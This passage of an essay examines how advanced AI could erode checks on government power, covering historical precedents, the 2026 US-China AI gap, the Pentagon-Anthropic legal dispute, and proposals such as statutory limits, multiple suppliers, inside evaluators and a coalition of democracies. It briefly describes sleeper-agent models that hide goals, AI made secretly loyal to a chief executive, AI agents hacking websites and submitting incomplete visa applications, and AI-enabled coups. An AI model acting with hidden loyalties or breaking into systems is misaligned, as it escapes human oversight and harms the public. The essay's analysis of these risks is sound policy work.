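Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt did much to produce democracy, because countries where more people own guns are not more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear. The British farm labourers of 1830 mostly broke machines and burned haystacks, yet their riots seem to have won votes for reform. AI could make surveillance and policing cheap enough to remove this kind of pressure as well.

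**Taxes.** If AI did most of the work, the government might collect most of its revenue from a few companies instead of from millions of wage earners. Von Knebel mentions the oil-rich Gulf states, which have stayed authoritarian despite their wealth. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Rome and Athens both received large sums from abroad, but only Roman commanders spent the money without seeking approval. Likewise, AI revenue from a few companies becomes dangerous when a president or a company can spend it without a vote, but Congress could still insist on one.

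With AI soldiers, the important question would be who can write and change their instructions. Augustus secured the legions with a retirement fund, but machines need neither land nor pensions. AI soldiers could be better than human ones in one respect: Sulla's troops agreed to march on Rome because they wanted plunder, while AI soldiers could refuse such an order every time if their designers built them to. However, Forethought's researchers warn that commanders may not trust machines to judge which orders are legal, and that presidents have a plausible reason to demand obedience, since they lawfully command the armed forces.

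Every earlier victor needed human labour. Roman generals needed tens of thousands of citizen soldiers, the British government in India relied on Indian soldiers and taxpayers, and the United States still needs volunteer soldiers, taxpayers and people to run its power stations. These people could strike, desert or refuse to pay. If AI replaced nearly all of them, the historical cases would be a poor guide, because every check on rulers in those cases ultimately relied on people the rulers could not do without.

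### Emergency powers and the missing enemy

The history of emergency powers applies more directly to AI. Forethought's researchers expect that war, or the threat of it, would lead governments to put AI into armies and offices with less scrutiny than usual. India kept its wartime emergency proclamations in force for years after the fighting stopped, and there is no obvious reason a government would give up AI systems more readily.

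A government might still be able to justify strict controls after its country gained a decisive lead in AI. If Davidson is right that a lead survives only when the leader prevents copying, it would need to control exports, research and company secrets for as long as it wanted to stay ahead. Secrecy rules like those of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would be much more intrusive for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, because ordinary companies use AI every day.

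Losing a common enemy may divide a republic less than Sallust thought. Warnings about China have done little to reduce hostility between American parties, so losing China as a rival would probably not increase that hostility much. But a decisive lead in AI could remove a source of pressure for civil rights. During the Cold War, the civil rights movement gained from the government's need for Black soldiers and foreign goodwill, and a government with such a lead might need neither.

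The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer its rivals between 1945 and 1949. That is a precedent for restraint, but for the reasons Bostrom gave, it is a weak guide to how a country would act if it could conquer others easily. Restraint abroad also did little to protect checks at home, since official secrecy grew in the same years.

### AI for courts, legislatures and citizens

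People who want to limit a government could use AI too. A legislator could use a capable AI assistant to check thousands of pages of military accounts, and a citizen without a lawyer could use one to challenge an official decision. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay, proposes using AI to improve how people govern themselves. Its author, a political economist whose research group builds experimental tools for self-government, also fears a society run for the few people who control the machines.

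Such help would be most useful where a check fails because nobody has enough time or expertise. It would do less where legislators don't want to act, as in India in 1975, when members of Parliament knew that opposition leaders were in prison.

Courts and officials might also lose some of their ability to explain decisions. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* (2026) warns that AI already affects important decisions in courts, policing and public administration, though its reasoning is often secret or too complicated to trace. A 2026 post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association quotes the legal scholar Matej Avbelj, who considers AI a major test for constitutional government because of its scale, speed and opacity. A judge can't properly review the refusal of a claim without being able to find out why the system refused it.

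Whether AI strengthens or weakens checks depends heavily on who has it. Forethought's researchers recommend sharing the most capable systems among several independent groups, so that the groups can restrain each other. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes a strategic case for sharing, arguing that China can always concentrate power more easily than the United States, so a democracy that centralises its AI gives up its main advantage in the competition. Aschenbrenner would answer that open laboratories are easy to steal from.

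Both concerns are reasonable, and access does not have to be all or nothing. The Bulletin article accepts that nobody should give an unknown person AI that could help make a dangerous germ. But a government could give known institutions, such as courts and legislative committees, access to powerful systems without releasing those systems to everybody.

### Less time to recover

Checks have often recovered after a failure. Athens restored its democracy within about a year of each coup, and Indian voters removed Gandhi after 21 months. Rome declined slowly enough that people had decades to change course. AI could shorten that time. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that self-improving AI could fit decades of technological development into a few years, and that democratic institutions may struggle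 to keep up.

Democracy might also become impossible to restore. Forethought's researchers think the leaders of a successful coup could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, because it could eventually replace even the people who had helped them. Earlier rulers did not have this option. The Four Hundred at Athens needed rowers and hoplites, and Indira Gandhi apparently still wanted voters' approval.

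Opponents of a bad government have also relied on places it did not control. Thrasybulus gathered his exiles in Thebes before he marched against the Thirty, and a quarrel among the Spartans helped him win. If a country had a decisive lead over all others, its exiles might find no government willing or able to protect them.

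## Who could check an American lead in AI in 2026

No country had decisive dominance through AI in late 2026. American companies had the strongest systems, but by most estimates Chinese developers were less than a year behind. Inside the United States, companies, courts and Congress could still restrain the government's use of AI. The extent of companies' power to do so was in dispute, because the Pentagon had blacklisted one that refused its terms. Federal judges disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal.

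### How far ahead American companies are

The smallest estimate of the American lead comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. On 5 October he put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 3 per cent, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

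The gap is much larger on another index. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 47, which is 28 per cent lower. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also reports estimates of the gap in months. In September Mozilla put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, three to six months behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap may since have grown to as much as nine months. In April the American standards agency NIST had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

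The percentages are the easiest of these figures to misread. No model can score above 100 on LiveBench, so the gap between good models shrinks as they approach the top, even if the leader is still improving quickly. Artificial Analysis had also just added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. These tests may explain part of the apparent widening of the gap.

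Estimates in months have problems too. They compare released models, and a company can keep a stronger one for its own use. Mozilla's estimate is about open-weight models, many but not all of which are Chinese. Some Chinese progress may also come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several Chinese companies deny relying on this. If they do rely on it, they could stay a few months behind for years without being able to overtake.

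None of these tests measures how many chips a country has. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, that country would get far more use out of them. The American government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. On the other hand, China makes most of the world's small drones, which matter in a war and which chatbot rankings don't measure.

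Even a nine-month lead is shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could decide a war, and he meant a lead in superintelligence, which nobody has yet. China also has nuclear weapons. But if AI begins to speed up AI research greatly, a lead of a few months would become a much larger difference in ability, so a small gap in 2026 may not stay small.

### Who controls the strongest systems

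Private companies hold the American lead in AI, and their boards have less power over them than their charters suggest. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold most of the votes, so the directors can't overrule them for long. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors, but nobody has yet seen it try to stop the company from doing something very profitable.

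Companies also decide who may use their most dangerous systems. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model only to a small group of testers. This keeps a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also gives a few people exclusive access, which Forethought's researchers count among the main ways AI could make a coup easier. The researchers would want more than one institution to know who is in the group and what its members are doing.

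On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026), but it has no legal force. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations.

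The Force might become a real check on companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes studying whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Clayton has a recent example in Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during testing between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports his view that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force also asked the president's science advisers at its first meeting to examine "model control and accountability".

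The Force can't do much to check the president, because it reports to him and his chief of staff. Its members include the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for blacklisting Anthropic. Another is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which Reuters says is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and the task force has no mandate to examine misuse by American officials.

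Congress will be better placed to act as a check from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Committees will be able to demand documents and testimony from companies and officials. In *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak considers investigations very likely. Some Republicans are interested too. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. New laws will be harder to pass. Novak's early count gave Democrats at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats. Even if they won every race then undecided, they would fall well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto.

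California requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. These state laws may expose a reckless company, but a state can't tell the Pentagon how to use the models it buys.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of who can say no came from a two-year contract, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration had renamed the Department of War, asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses".

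*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. Anthropic dropped its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 24 February Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for products that could endanger national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

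Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In the California case, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish Anthropic in this way. She also found the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had talked of declaring it essential to national security, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model.

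A month later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. A 2018 procurement law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for secret sabotage, not for a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

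The judges also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the company had no access to the models it had already supplied to the Pentagon, couldn't see how officials used them and could enforce its limits only through a contract. Katsas was considering the next version. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can't switch off a model it has handed over but still has influence over an army that depends on it for newer models.

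The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

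Emil Michael welcomed the September ruling because it meant that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He has a point, since voters chose the president but not Amodei, and a company that can veto military operations is not obviously safer than a general who can. But the government could have got what it wanted from another supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with that. By threatening the rest of Anthropic's business, the government made it much more expensive for any company to refuse in the future.

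Wartime made judges more cautious too. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". Still, Anthropic fared better than the telegraph companies that privately gave in to army officers in 1945. It refused publicly and got a hearing, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it.

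### Limits written into law

The usual objection to any new limit is that it would help China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Trump has argued that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage. If the American lead is three to nine months, a six-month pause could use up most or all of it. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a weaker one to most of the safeguards below, which would cost money, reduce secrecy or slow development somewhat without stopping it.

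Congress could settle the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon by writing the limits into law. When a contract allows every lawful use, the law is the only limit left. Congress could, for instance, require a warrant before officials use AI to search Americans' personal data, much as it did for wiretaps in 1978. Such a law would bind every supplier and every secretary of defence, and voters could change it.

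Forethought's researchers propose broader rules, under which government AI would not serve a party's interests and nobody would personally direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The second rule addresses armed force loyal to one person, which ended the Roman republic. It would be difficult to write, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other units from intervening. The limit on any one commander would therefore have to be low, and it would somehow have to apply to a president, who lawfully commands the whole military.

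In a war, such limits could put American forces at a disadvantage. American drones that need human approval to fire may lose to Chinese drones that don't. Congress could allow exceptions in an emergency, but it would need to make sure they ended. Under a rule like Britain's old one for its army, the authority to run military AI could lapse every year unless Congress voted to renew it. The president should not be able to renew it alone. This would keep a president from using emergency powers to hold that authority indefinitely.

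Laws also need somebody to enforce them, as judges did with the rule on wiretaps. Forethought's researchers want developers to build AI models that refuse illegal orders and requests to give their successors hidden loyalties. That might work well against a rogue officer, but it would also create what the Pentagon objected to, a weapon that might refuse a command. Congress would therefore have to decide openly which refusals it wanted.

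### Several suppliers

Forethought's researchers also want armies to buy AI from more than one company. If one company's systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive, the other companies' systems could still defend the government. But buying from several companies would cost more, give spies more places to steal from, and require the different systems to work together in battle.

The proposal works much better against a treacherous company than against a president. If all the suppliers build systems that obey the same commander, having five is no safer than one. Competition can even make a company's refusal less effective. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because he could buy from other companies. Several suppliers would protect citizens' rights only if the same legal limits applied to all of them.

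### Access for Congress, courts and outside evaluators

Congress can't supervise systems it doesn't understand. Forethought's researchers recommend building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. They also recommend that developers report what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company is using its computing power. Reports on computing power matter because a secret project to build weapons or a disloyal model would need a lot of it.

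This would help with the channels of money and emergency powers, since Congress and the courts could refuse funds or end an emergency. A committee with its own experts and its own access to strong models might have noticed the secret arms sales of the 1980s before journalists did. The main risk is to security, because every additional office with access is another target for Chinese spies. Staff would need vetting, and some would have to work in secure rooms. Congress already has a smaller step before it, a Senate bill that deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

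In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed another safeguard, which was to have outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. Anthropic promised to admit them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Forethought's work helps explain why working inside matters. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to the military systems they helped design. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Testing only the finished model may not reveal such a goal, so auditors would also need to examine the training data and the code.

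Evaluators could delay a release and would learn valuable secrets, but a bigger worry is who appoints them. A company that picks and pays its own evaluators can replace the difficult ones. Rome's extortion court was weak for a similar reason while senators judged other senators. Evaluators at a company would also miss some uses of its models. The Pentagon used special versions of Claude, and nobody outside the government could watch what officials did with them. An inspector with a security clearance and a duty to report to Congress would have to examine those versions too.

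### A project shared by democracies

The most ambitious proposal would put the strongest AI under the control of several governments. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought take Intelsat as their model. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes under interim terms, but the permanent agreement that replaced them in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent, so the leading country gave up formal control of an important technology.

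Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AI as capable as humans might gain so much power that it becomes a world government in practice. A single country's project could then turn into a dictatorship, but if several governments had real control over it, they could oppose any one of them that became authoritarian. The note recommends a coalition of democracies with weighted votes, under an agreement that expires after some years, because people will understand the problem better by then. Countries left out should share the benefits and get credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty. Otherwise they would have good reason to steal the models or attack the project.

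The note uses a rough count to explain the choice of democracies. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while moving from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. By this count, avoiding a dictatorship is much more urgent than including everyone. But people outside the coalition would have no vote in a government that ruled them, as was true of Athens' allies.

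Votes would be fixed in advance so that no country could win control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. According to the note, however, fixed votes could become very unfair over time, as the distribution of British parliamentary seats had by 1832.

The United States would have to share power it now holds alone. Trump said in September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A coalition without China avoids that obstacle, but its members would still need time to agree on decisions. It would also concentrate power in one project, which Forethought's earlier report on coups advises against unless other dangers make it necessary. If someone captured a coalition containing most rich democracies and every important chip factory, hardly anyone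 outside it would be strong enough to resist. The note presents its ideas as tentative and doesn't claim that they are best overall.

A shared project is the only one of the proposals that does much about rulers' reduced need for citizens, and it does so indirectly. No law or audit would make a government depend on human workers again if machines could replace them. A shared project would at least make the American government depend on other governments, because Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies make chips and equipment that the United States can't yet replace. The allies would keep that leverage only until the project could build its own factories, so a sensible ally would want to keep its chip plants at home.
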